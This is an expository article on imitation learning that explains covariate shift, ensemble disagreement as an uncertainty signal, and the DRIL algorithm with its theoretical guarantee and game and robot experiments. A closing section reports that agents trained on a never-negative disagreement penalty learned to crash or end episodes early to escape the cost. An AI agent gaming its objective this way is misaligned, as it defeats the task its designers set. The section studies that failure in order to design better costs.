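# Ensemble disagreement as a signal for staying near demonstrated behaviour in imitation learning

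## Why imitators drift from the demonstrations, and what ensemble disagreement measures

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from demonstrations by an expert, which may be a person or another program. The demonstrations are recorded states of the world, each paired with the action the expert took there. The program uses them to learn a policy, which is a rule that maps a state to an action or to probabilities over actions. The policy is now usually a neural network. The simplest method, behaviour cloning (BC), trains the policy by supervised learning to output the expert's action in each recorded state.

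Driving was an early application of imitation learning. ALVINN, a three-layer network from the late 1980s, turned a 30 by 32 pixel camera image into a steering command after about five minutes of training data per road type, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington. Suppose the driver who recorded that data kept to the middle of the lane. The cloned policy copies this almost perfectly, but at one bend it steers a little too wide and puts the car half a metre to the right. No recorded image shows the road from that position, so training did not constrain the network's output there. The next command may well be worse, and the one after that responds to an even less familiar image.

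This gap between the states in the training data and the states the imitator encounters when it acts is called covariate shift. Dean Pomerleau, who designed ALVINN, noticed it in 1989. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020) quote his remark that the network also needs examples of "how to recover once a mistake has been made". Demonstrations from a careful driver contain very few such examples.

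### What one mistake can cost

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse an imitator can do than the expert. Suppose an episode lasts T steps (the horizon), each step costs between 0 and 1, and the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the states the expert visits. The imitator's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most εT². The bound grows with T² because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can raise the cost of every step after it.

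The bound is tight, and a problem with three states is enough to reach it. The expert acts correctly in a start state for one step, then spends the rest of the episode in a second state. A wrong action at the start leads to a third state that the expert never visits. Suppose a policy errs at the start with probability εT, behaves perfectly in the second state and always errs in the third. The expert spends only 1/T of its time in the start state, so the policy's average error on the demonstrations is ε. But with probability εT the policy errs for the whole episode, making about T mistakes. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, it matches the expert 99.9% of the time in the states the expert visits, yet averages 10 mistakes per episode. If mistakes at the same rate were isolated, the average would be 0.1.

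Access to the expert during training changes how far a policy's cost can exceed the expert's. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The current policy acts, the expert supplies the right action for every state it reached, and the algorithm adds those pairs to the dataset and retrains. Each request to the expert is a query. A policy with error ε on the states it visits itself has an expected cost at most uTε higher than the expert's, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof considers what happens when the expert takes control one step earlier at a time, starting from the end of the episode. Each of the T changes alters the expected cost by at most u times the chance of a mistake at that step.

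If the expert can bring the car back to its lane within a few steps, u is a constant and the bound is of order εT. If one mistake puts the car in a ditch, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic in T again. The error ε is averaged over the expert's states in the cloning bound but over the learner's own states in the DAgger bound. DAgger queries the expert to make the error on those states small.

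### How far the quadratic cost survives

For more than a decade, these two bounds were the standard argument against plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that much of the gap came from the loss function and its analysis. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is already common in practice and penalises the policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each expert action. Given n demonstrated episodes and a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert, the older argument yields a per-step error of order log|Π|/n and then multiplies it by T². The logarithmic loss gives a stronger guarantee, because the probability that the imitator departs from the expert *anywhere* in the episode is also of order log|Π|/n. A departure can reduce the total reward by at most R, the range of that reward. The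 shortfall is therefore of order R·log|Π|/n, which is linear in T when every step carries its own reward and independent of T when only the final outcome counts.

Covariate shift does not affect this argument, because the imitator and a deterministic expert pass through the same states until the first departure. The probability of a departure is therefore the same whichever of them chooses the actions.

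This result requires a deterministic expert, a policy class Π that contains it, and one set of parameters shared across all time steps. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows with T, so the quadratic dependence on T returns and DAgger keeps its advantage wherever the expert can recover from mistakes. With a stochastic expert and rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as T². When all three conditions hold, Foster and colleagues prove that querying the expert cannot improve on cloning in general. In their experiments on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and the Atari game BeamRider, the imitator's shortfall in normalised reward did not grow with the horizon, which is consistent with the theory.

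Later work has mostly explored what happens outside those conditions. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that wants to match a clean expert but sees demonstrations in which each action is drawn from a noise distribution with probability η. The number of demonstrations that offline learning needs grows like (1−η)^(−T), a factor of about 38,000 for η = 0.1 and T = 100. If the learner can query the expert on the states it reaches itself, the requirement falls to a polynomial in T. Offline learning can be hard even over short horizons. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) constructs two-step tasks in which the learner has only two candidates for the expert's value function (its expected future reward), yet any offline method needs data in proportion to the number of states.

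The guarantee of Foster and colleagues does not carry over to continuous actions, such as steering angles. It requires the learner to match the expert's action exactly with high probability, and no learner can reproduce a real-valued angle with perfect precision. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error in execution can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in T. This holds even in systems where disturbances die away exponentially fast, provided the imitator is a smooth, deterministic function of the current state. The proof uses two possible systems, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which one it faces. Any smooth policy that imitates the expert well on the data destabilises one of them. If the system itself may be unstable, no offline method can avoid the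 exponential factor.

These are worst cases, as the Walker2d result suggests, and several common practices avoid them. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that action chunking, in which the policy commits to a short sequence of actions, is enough to avoid them when the system is stable on its own. When it isn't, it helps to add noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the demonstrations include recoveries. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that the error from rounding continuous actions to a finite set grows only polynomially with the horizon if the dynamics are stable and the policy is suitably smooth.

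In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) examined which part of chunking improves performance. On Libero-90, a suite of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, a policy acting on the current observation succeeded 68.9% of the time and a chunked policy 89.2%. A policy that chose one action at a time from an older observation reached 94.0%. Older observations are closer to the training data because they precede much of the drift. On another benchmark, Robomimic, delay alone helped less than chunking. The remaining benefit resembled that of an ensemble, since a chunked policy learns to predict each action from observations of several different ages. That benefit comes from combining the predictions, whereas the methods that follow use the spread among predictions.

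### How an ensemble is made, and what its spread measures

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task on the same data, but made to differ in some way. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) start each network from different random weights, shuffle the data differently for each, and recommend five members. Bootstrap resampling, an older method, gives each member its own dataset, drawn with replacement from the original and equal to it in size. Such a sample contains on average about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that losing the rest hurt their networks more than the added variety helped.

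Imitation learners often resample anyway. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) uses both methods for five cloned drivers and trains each for 2,000 passes without early stopping, so that the members fit the demonstrations closely but extrapolate differently. Dropout requires less training computation. It switches off a random selection of a network's units during training. If this continues at run time, each selection, or mask, gives a slightly different network, so one training run yields an ensemble with shared weights.

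Where demonstrations are dense, the training loss pushes every member towards the same output. Where there are none, members can disagree because each one's output depends on its own starting weights and sample of the data. A toy calculation, using a model that Brantley and colleagues apply to the three-state problem, shows how quickly data produce agreement. Each member draws its probability of turning left from the posterior given the demonstrations, starting from a uniform prior. With no demonstrations of a state, the variance of this probability across members is 1/12, or 0.083. After ten demonstrations that all turn left it is 0.006, and after a hundred it is 0.0001.

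In the car example, five models give "turn left" probabilities of 0.90, 0.92, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.89 in a familiar bend. The mean is 0.90, and the squared deviations sum to 0.0010, so the variance is 0.0010 / 5 = 0.0002. When the car is half a metre off course, the same models give 0.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2. The mean is then 0.46 and the variance 0.09, which is about 450 times as large and close to what random guesses between 0 and 1 would produce.

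This spread is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more data would remove. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variation in the expert or the world, and more of the same data does not reduce it. An ensemble can roughly separate the two. For regression, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the aleatoric part as the average of the members' predicted variances and the epistemic part as the variance of their predicted means. For a choice between two actions, a member that gives "left" the probability p has a variance of p(1−p), which is used to calculate the figures below.

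| Situation | Five probabilities of "turn left" | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part (disagreement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bend | 0.90, 0.92, 0.88, 0.91, 0.89 | 0.0898 | 0.0002 |
| Half a metre off course | 0.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.1580 | 0.0904 |
| Every member undecided | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0 |
| Members confident in different answers | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.1944 |

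The last two rows follow a contrast in *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating the two parts separately. The averaged prediction is close to 50/50 in both rows, so only the spread distinguishes them. With more than two actions, a common measure sums the variances over all actions, as *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) does for climate forecasts. For two actions, this sum is twice the disagreement in the table.

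Researchers disagree about whether the spread should be called "epistemic". Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, start from a bootstrap estimate that they prove correct in the limit of large data, assuming the model class contains the truth. They divide it into a part due to resampling the data and a part due to randomness in training. An ensemble with different random starts captures the training part, which was the larger of the two in their classification experiments. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) goes further and argues that, for networks trained once on a fixed dataset, the spread is initialisation noise whose size is fixed by a training setting. In its linear example, the ensemble's estimate of the variance is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², where α is the scale of the initial weights and τ is the scale of the prior.

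That criticism is less damaging for imitation than it sounds. In the linear example, the factor is the same for every input, so disagreement still ranks inputs from familiar to strange, even though its absolute size means little. A designer needs only this ranking if the threshold above which a state counts as unfamiliar is based on the disagreement found on the demonstrations themselves. With deep networks, the ranking is not guaranteed to be preserved.

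### A missed alarm and a false one

Suppose all five models give "turn left" a probability of 0.95 at a junction where the expert would turn right. The variance is zero, so disagreement doesn't flag the error. The models share an architecture and most of their data, so they can easily share a bias, for instance if left turns in the demonstrations happened to coincide with shadows across the road. Disagreement doesn't directly compare an input with the training inputs, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out for networks that stand in for engineering simulations, and highly correlated models show low uncertainty even when they share a wrong answer.

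*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which graph networks, which smooth information across the nodes of a graph, converged to nearly the same function from independent starts. Under covariate shift, their errors grew but the ensemble members still agreed. Driving policies are rarely graph networks, so the result is weak evidence of how often they fail this way, but it shows that different random seeds do not guarantee different functions.

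The opposite error, high disagreement in a familiar state, can arise when the expert has more than one good option. For example, the expert might pass a tree in the road on the left in five demonstrations and on the right in five others. If each member learns the proportion of left turns in its own bootstrap sample, that proportion has a variance of 0.25/10 = 0.025 across samples, more than a hundred times the figure for the familiar bend. With a thousand demonstrations the variance would fall to 0.00025, and the false alarm would almost disappear. If each member instead commits to one side, disagreement is higher and can exceed the level seen when the car is in an unfamiliar state, as in the last row of the table.

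When policies output a single steering angle and train on squared error, every ensemble member converges, given enough data, on the average of left and right. That angle steers into the tree, yet the members' predictions show almost no variance. Petrazzini and Antonelo point to earlier work by Celemin and Kober that separates ambiguity in the demonstrations from lack of data before deciding whether to ask a person for feedback. Variance across the members' predictions alone cannot distinguish the two.

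### The general form of the penalty

Most uses of the signal in training fit one expression, which the imitator minimises:

imitation loss on the demonstrations + λ × expected disagreement on the imitator's own rollouts

A rollout is a sequence of states and actions produced by running the policy, and λ sets the weight of the disagreement penalty. The imitation loss governs behaviour in states the expert visited. The disagreement penalty discourages the policy from going elsewhere, which gives it a reason to return even though the demonstrations may never have shown a return. In the familiar bend, the five probabilities of "turn right" are 0.10, 0.08, 0.12, 0.09 and 0.11, and their variance is also 0.0002. The imitation loss is still needed because disagreement is equally low for the action the expert takes and the one the expert avoids, so the penalty cannot distinguish them.

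The designer still has to choose which models to include in the ensemble. DRIL, the method of Brantley and colleagues, uses cloned policies, whose disagreement marks states where the expert's choice is uncertain. The alternative is to use dynamics models, which predict the next state from the current state and action, and whose disagreement marks actions with uncertain consequences. The two signals can differ. In an empty car park, for example, the car's motion may be perfectly predictable while the demonstrations leave open where the expert would go. Dynamics models can also learn from any driving, good or bad, which matters when expert data are scarce. They also allow rollouts in simulation. Without a dynamics model, a penalty on disagreement among cloned policies requires the imperfect imitator to drive in the real world.

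A system can also use disagreement after training. A planner can score candidate action sequences and penalise those on which the models disagree, without changing the models. Or the system can call the expert whenever disagreement exceeds a threshold. The threshold then replaces λ in controlling the trade-off between the two errors. With a low threshold, the system calls the expert at every ambiguous tree, while a high one leaves the imitator driving when it is already off course.

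## Penalising disagreement among cloned policies: the DRIL algorithm and its guarantee

Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning (DRIL), which Brantley and colleagues presented in 2020, adds the disagreement among cloned policies to the cloning loss with equal weight, so λ is 1 in the general form above. A reinforcement-learning algorithm reduces the disagreement term by running the policy, recording the cost of each step, and making an action more likely if a lower total cost followed it. DRIL's cost function comes from an ensemble trained once on the demonstrations, whereas in most applications a designer writes it for the task.

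### The algorithm step by step

1. Draw five bootstrap samples of the demonstrations and clone one policy from each. These five form the ensemble.
2. Clone a sixth policy, the imitator, from the demonstrations. The code that Brantley, Sun and Henaff released starts from this cloned policy, so reinforcement learning does not begin from random behaviour.
3. For each demonstrated state and action, compute the variance of the five probabilities that the ensemble gives to that action. The 98th percentile of these variances is the threshold, q.
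4. Run the imitator in the environment. A step costs −1 if the variance for the action taken is at most q, and +1 if it is higher.
5. Make one gradient update that lowers the cloning loss on a small batch of demonstrations, then one that lowers the expected cost on the imitator's own rollouts. Repeat steps 4 and 5.

The raw cost of action a in state s, before the threshold turns it into −1 or +1, is

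C(s, a) = (1/5) Σᵢ (πᵢ(a|s) − π̄(a|s))²

where πᵢ(a|s) is the probability that member i gives to the action and π̄(a|s) is the average over the five members. To choose the threshold, Brantley and colleagues tried the 80th, 90th, 95th and 98th percentiles on the Atari game Space Invaders, then kept the 98th for every other task. At the 80th percentile, a fifth of the expert's own steps would have counted as unfamiliar.

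Suppose q is 0.002 in the car example. In the familiar bend the variance is 0.0002, so each step has a cost of −1. Half a metre off course the variance is 0.09, so each step has a cost of +1. With two actions the variance is the same for both, so the cost of that step is the same whether the car steers left or right. The steering does affect later costs. Over the next 100 steps, a car that stays off course accumulates a cost of +100, while one that is back in its lane after five steps accumulates 5 − 95 = −90. Reinforcement learning traces this difference back to the steering that produced it, so the imitator can learn a recovery that nobody demonstrated. However, it learns the quickest way back to low disagreement, which may not be how the expert would recover.

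DRIL needs no task reward or further expert labels, but it must run the imitator in the environment, often for a long time. The published training curves for Atari games extend to 20 million steps, which is feasible in a game but impractical for a car on a public road. DRIL's cost function stays fixed because the ensemble does. Adversarial imitation methods are less stable because they train a classifier to tell the imitator's behaviour from the expert's and keep updating it as the imitator improves.

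The clipped cost can be positive or negative, which matters wherever the imitator can end an episode. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) explain that an always-positive reward biases an agent towards survival and an always-negative one towards ending the episode early. Raw variance is never negative, so an imitator penalised for it can lower its total cost by crashing. Brantley and colleagues suggest this as one reason the raw cost did worse than the clipped cost in their games.

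Clipping introduces the opposite bias, towards longer episodes. The threshold is set so that about 98% of the demonstrated steps get a cost of −1 and 2% get +1, an average of −0.96. An imitator that behaves like the expert for 1,000 steps therefore accumulates a cost of about −960, and it loses some of that benefit if the episode ends early. This helps in a game that stops when the player dies. In a task that the expert finishes quickly, such as parking, the same cost favours driving round the car park for as long as the ensemble's disagreement stays below the threshold.

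### Why the cloning loss has to stay

Brantley and colleagues use a small example to show how an imitator that minimises disagreement alone can go wrong. Four states, numbered 0 to 3, lie in a row. The agent starts in state 1, can move left or right, and earns a reward of 1 for each step in state 3. The demonstrator always moves right, except that in state 2 it moves left one time in ten.

If every ensemble member trains on the full dataset, they all learn the same probabilities in state 2, 0.9 for right and 0.1 for left, and the variance is zero for both actions. The disagreement cost is then the same for an imitator that always moves left from state 2 and one that moves left with probability 0.2. The first shuttles between states 1 and 2 forever and never earns any reward, even though it only takes actions that the demonstrator also took. The second reaches state 3 within three attempts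 99% of the time and stays there.

Bootstrap sampling changes this very little. If the demonstrations contain 100 visits to state 2, the learned probability of moving left has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 / 100 = 0.0009 across resampled datasets. The disagreement cost discourages both imitators from entering state 0, which never appears in the demonstrations, but only the cloning loss distinguishes them. In state 2, the shuttling imitator's probabilities differ from the demonstrator's by 0.9, while the successful imitator's differ by 0.1.

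Arulkumaran and Lillrank tested the disagreement reward without the cloning updates, using dropout in place of separately trained policies. On the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, the imitator scored −1,416, while plain cloning scored 509. The same reinforcement-learning algorithm reached 1,299 when it received the true task reward, so the disagreement reward is a more likely cause of the failure than the algorithm. Several other learned rewards failed almost as badly on that robot. The disagreement reward also scored lower than cloning on two of the other three robots, but on the third, Walker2D, it scored 591 to cloning's 220.

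In a later talk, *Expert-In-The-Loop For Sequential Decision-Making And Predictions*, Brantley reports a broader comparison that added cloning updates to adversarial methods and to other methods with learned rewards. The updates improved performance regardless of the task or algorithm. So when DRIL outperforms a method without cloning updates, some of its advantage may come from those updates rather than from the disagreement signal.

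### The guarantee

The theory concerns three quantities for a policy π, which this section calls M, B and D:

- M(π), the true imitation error, is the average distance between π's action probabilities and the expert's, over the states that π visits.
- B(π), the cloning loss, is the same distance averaged over the states that the expert visits.
- D(π), the disagreement penalty, is the average of the raw variance C(s, a) over the states and actions in π's own rollouts.

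The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. It lies between 0 and 1. The imitator should have a low M, but nobody can compute M without asking the expert what to do in the imitator's states. DRIL minimises B + D instead, and the guarantee describes how well B + D substitutes for M.

The answer depends on a split of the states into a familiar set U and everything outside it. Brantley and colleagues define two numbers for any such set:

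- α(U) is the largest ratio, over all states in U and all policies in the class Π, between how often a policy visits a state and how often the expert does.
- β(U) is the smallest variance of the ensemble's probabilities, over all states outside U and all actions.

The coefficient κ is the smallest value of α(U)/β(U) over all U. In the driving example, U might be the set of positions in the lane. Then α(U) is small if no policy can spend much more time at any of those positions than the expert does, and β(U) is large if the ensemble disagrees about every action at every position off the lane. The algorithm doesn't need to compute κ or choose U, because both appear only in the analysis.

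The central lemma is that M(π) ≤ κ(B(π) + D(π)) for every policy π in Π. The proof splits M(π) into the error inside U and the error outside U.

Inside U, the policy visits each state at most α(U) times as often as the expert does. Its error there is therefore at most α(U)·B(π), where B(π) is the error measured on the expert's states.

For every state outside U, the proof uses the largest possible distance from the expert, which is 1. The error from these states is therefore at most the fraction of time the policy spends in them. Each step outside U adds at least β(U) to the disagreement penalty before averaging, so this fraction is at most D(π)/β(U).

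Adding the two parts gives M ≤ α(U)·B + D/β(U). Since α(U) is at least 1 and β(U) is at most 1, the ratio α(U)/β(U) is at least as large as either coefficient, so replacing both coefficients with this ratio gives the lemma. This makes the bound looser than necessary, because the larger of α(U) and 1/β(U) would also work. With α(U) = 5 and β(U) = 1/12, for example, the coefficient would be 12 instead of 60.

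The lemma is useful only if some policy makes B + D small. The expert's own policy does, provided that it belongs to Π. Its cloning loss is zero. Its disagreement penalty is the ensemble's variance on the expert's own states and actions, which is small because every member imitates the expert well there. If each member has a cloning loss of at most ε, Brantley and colleagues bound the expert's penalty by 2ε. (The variance around the mean is never larger than the mean squared distance from any other value, including the expert's probability, so ε would be enough.)

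The proof then assumes an optimiser that always comes within ε of the lowest possible loss. For the policy it returns, B + D is at most 3ε, so by the lemma the policy's true imitation error is at most 3κε. The final step converts this error, measured on the policy's own states, into cost, using the theorem of Ross and colleagues behind the DAgger bound. The imitator's expected total cost is at most 3uκεT higher than the expert's, where u is again the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards.

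This bound is linear in T if u and κ don't grow with T. DAgger's corresponding bound is uεT, so replacing the expert's answers with disagreement makes the bound 3κ times larger. Numbers between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, so κ is at least 4 and the factor is at least 12, unless U contains every state. Both bounds become quadratic in T if u is of order T.

### Three states, worked through

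We can calculate α(U) exactly for Ross and Bagnell's three-state problem, in which one wrong action at the start leads to a state the expert never visits. Let U contain the start state and the second state. Every policy, including the expert, spends exactly one step in the start state. The expert spends the remaining T − 1 steps in the second state, and no policy can spend more. The ratio of a policy's visits to the expert's therefore never exceeds 1 in either state, so α(U) = 1.

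The third state is the only one outside U, and it never appears in the demonstrations. With a large ensemble, the variance of the members' random draws there is close to 1/12, as in the earlier toy calculation, so κ is at most about 12. A step costs 1 when the imitator's action differs from the expert's and 0 otherwise, so u = 1. The excess cost is at most 3 × 12 × εT = 36εT, which is lower than the cloning bound of εT² once T exceeds 36.

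With only five members, the expected variance is 4/5 of 1/12, or 1/15. That value gives a κ of 15 and a break-even horizon of 45 steps. A particular five draws may also lie close together, which would raise κ further. Brantley and colleagues write κ in their slides as 12 plus a term inversely proportional to the size of the ensemble.

The faulty policy from the previous section, with T = 100 and ε = 0.001, has a cloning loss of only 0.001 but spends 9.9% of its time in the third state. If the ensemble agrees in the other two states, the policy's disagreement penalty is 0.099/12 = 0.00825. Adding the penalty raises the loss to 0.00925, about nine times the cloning loss alone. The true imitation error is 0.1, just under the lemma's limit of 12 × 0.00925 = 0.111.

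The imitator cannot learn the right action in the third state from the penalty, because both actions there incur the same penalty of 1/12 and the data favours neither. It can learn to avoid the state by choosing correctly at the start, since a wrong first choice incurs a total penalty of 99/12, or about 8.3, over the rest of a 100-step episode.

Brantley and colleagues also ran experiments on this problem with 1, 5 and 10 demonstrations and horizons of up to 500 steps, repeating each setting 500 times. For cloning, they drew one policy from the posterior distribution given the demonstrations. For DRIL, they drew five, used the negative variance as a reward, added a second reward for actions that the demonstrations made likely, and trained on the sum with tabular Q-learning, a standard method for small problems. Cloning did well on average but had a very high excess cost in some trials, especially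 with few demonstrations. DRIL's excess cost was low in all trials and stayed nearly constant as the horizon grew, even with one demonstration.

The cloning baseline in this experiment was weaker than necessary. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that cloning loses nothing on the three-state problem after a single demonstration. One episode shows the right action in both states the expert visits, and a learner that copies those actions exactly never reaches the third. A policy drawn at random from the distribution can still favour an action the expert never took. The experiment therefore shows that the disagreement penalty protects a learner that fits the demonstrations imperfectly. Neural networks often do, but a table with three rows can fit them exactly.

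### How demanding the assumptions are

A large β(U) is the hardest condition to satisfy, because β is a minimum over every state outside U. Suppose that all five driving models output "turn left" at a junction that the expert never visited. If the junction lies outside U, β(U) is zero. If it lies inside U, α(U) is infinite whenever some policy in Π can reach it, because the expert never does. One reachable state of this kind therefore makes κ infinite and leaves no guarantee, even if the imitator would almost never go there. If the variance at the junction were 0.0002, as in the familiar bend, κ would be at least 5,000, and the bound would improve on εT² only for episodes of more than 15,000 steps (with u = 1).

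Rare states weaken the guarantee even if the expert has visited them. Suppose the expert passes a certain lay-by once in 10,000 steps, and some policy in Π could park there for almost the whole episode. Including the lay-by in U makes α(U) nearly 10,000. Leaving it out requires the ensemble to disagree strongly about a state that appears in the demonstrations.

The minimum in β also covers every action. With two actions this makes no difference, because their variances are equal. With more than two, β(U) is near zero if all the members give any one action a probability near zero, even if they disagree about most of the others. Even without such agreement, κ rises with the number of actions. The table extends the calculation for the third state to k actions, assuming a large ensemble whose action probabilities are sampled uniformly, for each member, from all possible distributions over the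 actions. The variance for each action is then (k − 1)/(k²(k + 1)).

| Number of actions | Variance in an unseen state | κ when α = 1 | Horizon above which 3κεT is lower than εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.083 | 12 | 36 |
| 6 | 0.020 | 50 | 151 |
| 18 (a full Atari joystick) | 0.0028 | 362 | 1,086 |

These difficulties concern the worst case. The outside part of the proof needs only the average variance over the actions the imitator takes, and an imitator that starts from a cloned policy will rarely choose an action that the whole ensemble rules out. But the published theorem does not use this.

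The proof also uses the raw variance, whereas the working algorithm uses the clipped cost. If the clipped cost is rescaled to 0 and 1, and disagreement exceeds the threshold for every action in every state outside U, the same argument holds with β = 1, so the exact size of the variance no longer matters. But the expert's own penalty can't fall below about 0.02, because the threshold is set so that about 2% of the expert's steps exceed it, however accurate the ensemble becomes. The bound becomes roughly uα(0.02 + ε)T. Over 100 steps with u = α = 1, the 0.02 term alone adds two mistakes to the bound, although the imitator need not make them.

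The theorem does not cover continuous actions. For these, Petrazzini and Antonelo compute the cost as aᵀΣa, where a is the vector of control values (steering and throttle or brake) and Σ is the covariance matrix of the five members' predicted actions. This is the variance of the predictions along the direction of a, multiplied by the squared length of a, so small actions have a low cost however much the members disagree. Suppose the five members propose steering values of −0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.9 and −0.3, a variance of 0.37, with no throttle or brake. The cost is then 0.093 for steering at 0.5, 0.004 for steering at 0.1, and zero for doing nothing. With this cost, β as defined would be zero for every U that leaves out some state. In their racing experiments, the cost for one type of imitator often stayed below the threshold even when the car was leaving the track.

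The assumption about optimisation is also strong. The theorem uses the same ε for the supervised training of the ensemble and the joint minimisation of B + D. Supervised training can often get close to its minimum, but the joint problem includes reinforcement learning with a neural network, which can stall far from the best policy. In that case, ε must be large enough to cover the shortfall. The ensemble must also be accurate on all the states that the expert tends to visit, including those missing from the recorded episodes. With one or two demonstrations, many of these states may be missing, and the penalty pushes the imitator away from them even though the expert would go there.

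The εT² bound is a lenient standard of comparison, because Foster and colleagues later removed the quadratic dependence on T for plain cloning under certain conditions. DRIL's theorem also assumes one of these conditions, that Π contains the expert's policy, but its proof allows a stochastic expert, so its bound can still be useful in that case.

Rajaraman and colleagues show that some assumption like a small κ is unavoidable for a learner with limited access to the environment. They construct problems with |S| states on which every learner given n demonstrated episodes falls short of the expert by at least order |S|T²/n. The bound holds even if the learner can spend n episodes in the environment and query the expert throughout. In a state it has never visited, such a learner has no information about the expert's action or where its own actions lead.

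DRIL can practise for far more than n episodes, so this limit does not apply to it directly. A closer comparison is a learner that knows exactly how the environment responds to each action, whose corresponding lower limit is |S|T/n. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm for this setting, Mimic-MD, copies a deterministic expert in every demonstrated state and chooses its behaviour elsewhere by matching the expert's distribution of states. Its shortfall is at most of the order of |S|T^(3/2)/n, and this bound does not require anything like a small κ.

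## DRIL in games and simulated robots

In 2020, Brantley and colleagues tested DRIL on six Atari games and six control tasks with simulated robots and vehicles. In the games, the policy receives screen images and chooses among a few joystick actions. In the control tasks, its input is typically a short list of measurements, such as joint angles, and it outputs continuous actions. DRIL's advantage over cloning was large in the games and small in most of the control tasks.

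### Atari games

The games were Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Breakout, BeamRider, Pong and Q*bert. Pretrained agents from a public code repository were the experts and supplied 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 or 20 trajectories. Brantley and colleagues trained each method with four random seeds and compared the median final scores. DRIL scored higher than cloning in most games and with most numbers of trajectories, often by a wide margin, and in many cases it matched the expert with only a few trajectories. Four seeds is a small number, but in 2026 Petrazzini and Antonelo also found that DRIL outscored cloning on Breakout, with mean scores of 355 and 5 from a single trajectory.

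The comparison also included generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the best-known method that rewards an imitator for fooling a classifier. Brantley and colleagues tuned it on Breakout with ten trajectories, trying several learning rates and numbers of classifier updates, and no setting beat cloning. This is weak evidence against adversarial methods in general, because they accept that more sophisticated adversarial training might have done better, and the GAIL code used a simple image network in place of its original classifier.

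They also plotted DRIL's average cost per step in four of the games, using three trajectories. The cost fell in all four as the game score rose, but it was low from the start. In Ms. Pac-Man it stayed between about −0.94 and −1, so no more than about 3% of the imitator's steps were above the disagreement threshold at any stage. In Breakout the highest values were near −0.7, which corresponds to about 15% of steps.

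### What each part of the algorithm contributes

To separate the effects of DRIL's components, Brantley and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time in three games, again with three trajectories.

| Version | Space Invaders | Breakout | BeamRider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DRIL, ensemble of five policies | 555.7 | 286.7 | 2033.4 |
| Dropout in place of the ensemble | 581.4 | 205.4 | 2124.5 |
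| Raw variance in place of the clipped cost | 421.8 | 70.9 | 1265.5 |
| No cloning loss | 102.1 | 78.3 | 538.4 |
| Cloning alone | 257.0 | 2.7 | 689.7 |

The dropout version switches off 10% of the units in every layer except the last and measures the variance across five dropout masks. It scored about 5% higher than the ensemble in two games and 28% lower in Breakout, so it is a reasonable substitute where training takes a lot of compute.

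DRIL without the cloning loss scored lower than plain cloning in Space Invaders and BeamRider, but much higher in Breakout. In every game, full DRIL scored more than the sum of those two scores (286.7 against 81.0 in Breakout), probably because the cloning loss and the disagreement penalty each make up for a weakness in the other.

### How a constant penalty rewards crashing

Replacing the clipped cost with the raw variance lowered the score by 24% in Space Invaders, 38% in BeamRider and 75% in Breakout. Brantley and colleagues suggest that the imitator learned to end its episodes early because the raw cost is never negative, so playing longer can't reduce the total and usually adds to it.

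In the driving example, this can make a crash the better choice. Suppose the episode ends when the car leaves the road. A careful drive of 1,000 steps at the variance of the familiar bend, 0.0002, has a total cost of 0.2. If the car instead swerves off the road and spends two steps at a variance of 0.09 before the episode ends, the total is 0.18. Under the clipped cost, the careful drive totals −1,000 and the crash +2, so the careful drive becomes the better choice.

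Ford, Gardner and colleagues (2024) observed this behaviour in *Continuous Mean-Zero Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning (CMZ-DRIL)*. They trained an agent with a penalty proportional to disagreement on CartPole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. The agent quickly drove the cart out of bounds, which ended the episode and the penalties.

Early termination is only one possible explanation for the Atari scores. Raw variances are also far smaller than 1, so with the same training settings the disagreement cost has much less influence relative to the cloning loss. That alone would move the scores away from full DRIL's and towards plain cloning's, and the raw-cost scores lie between the two in all three games.

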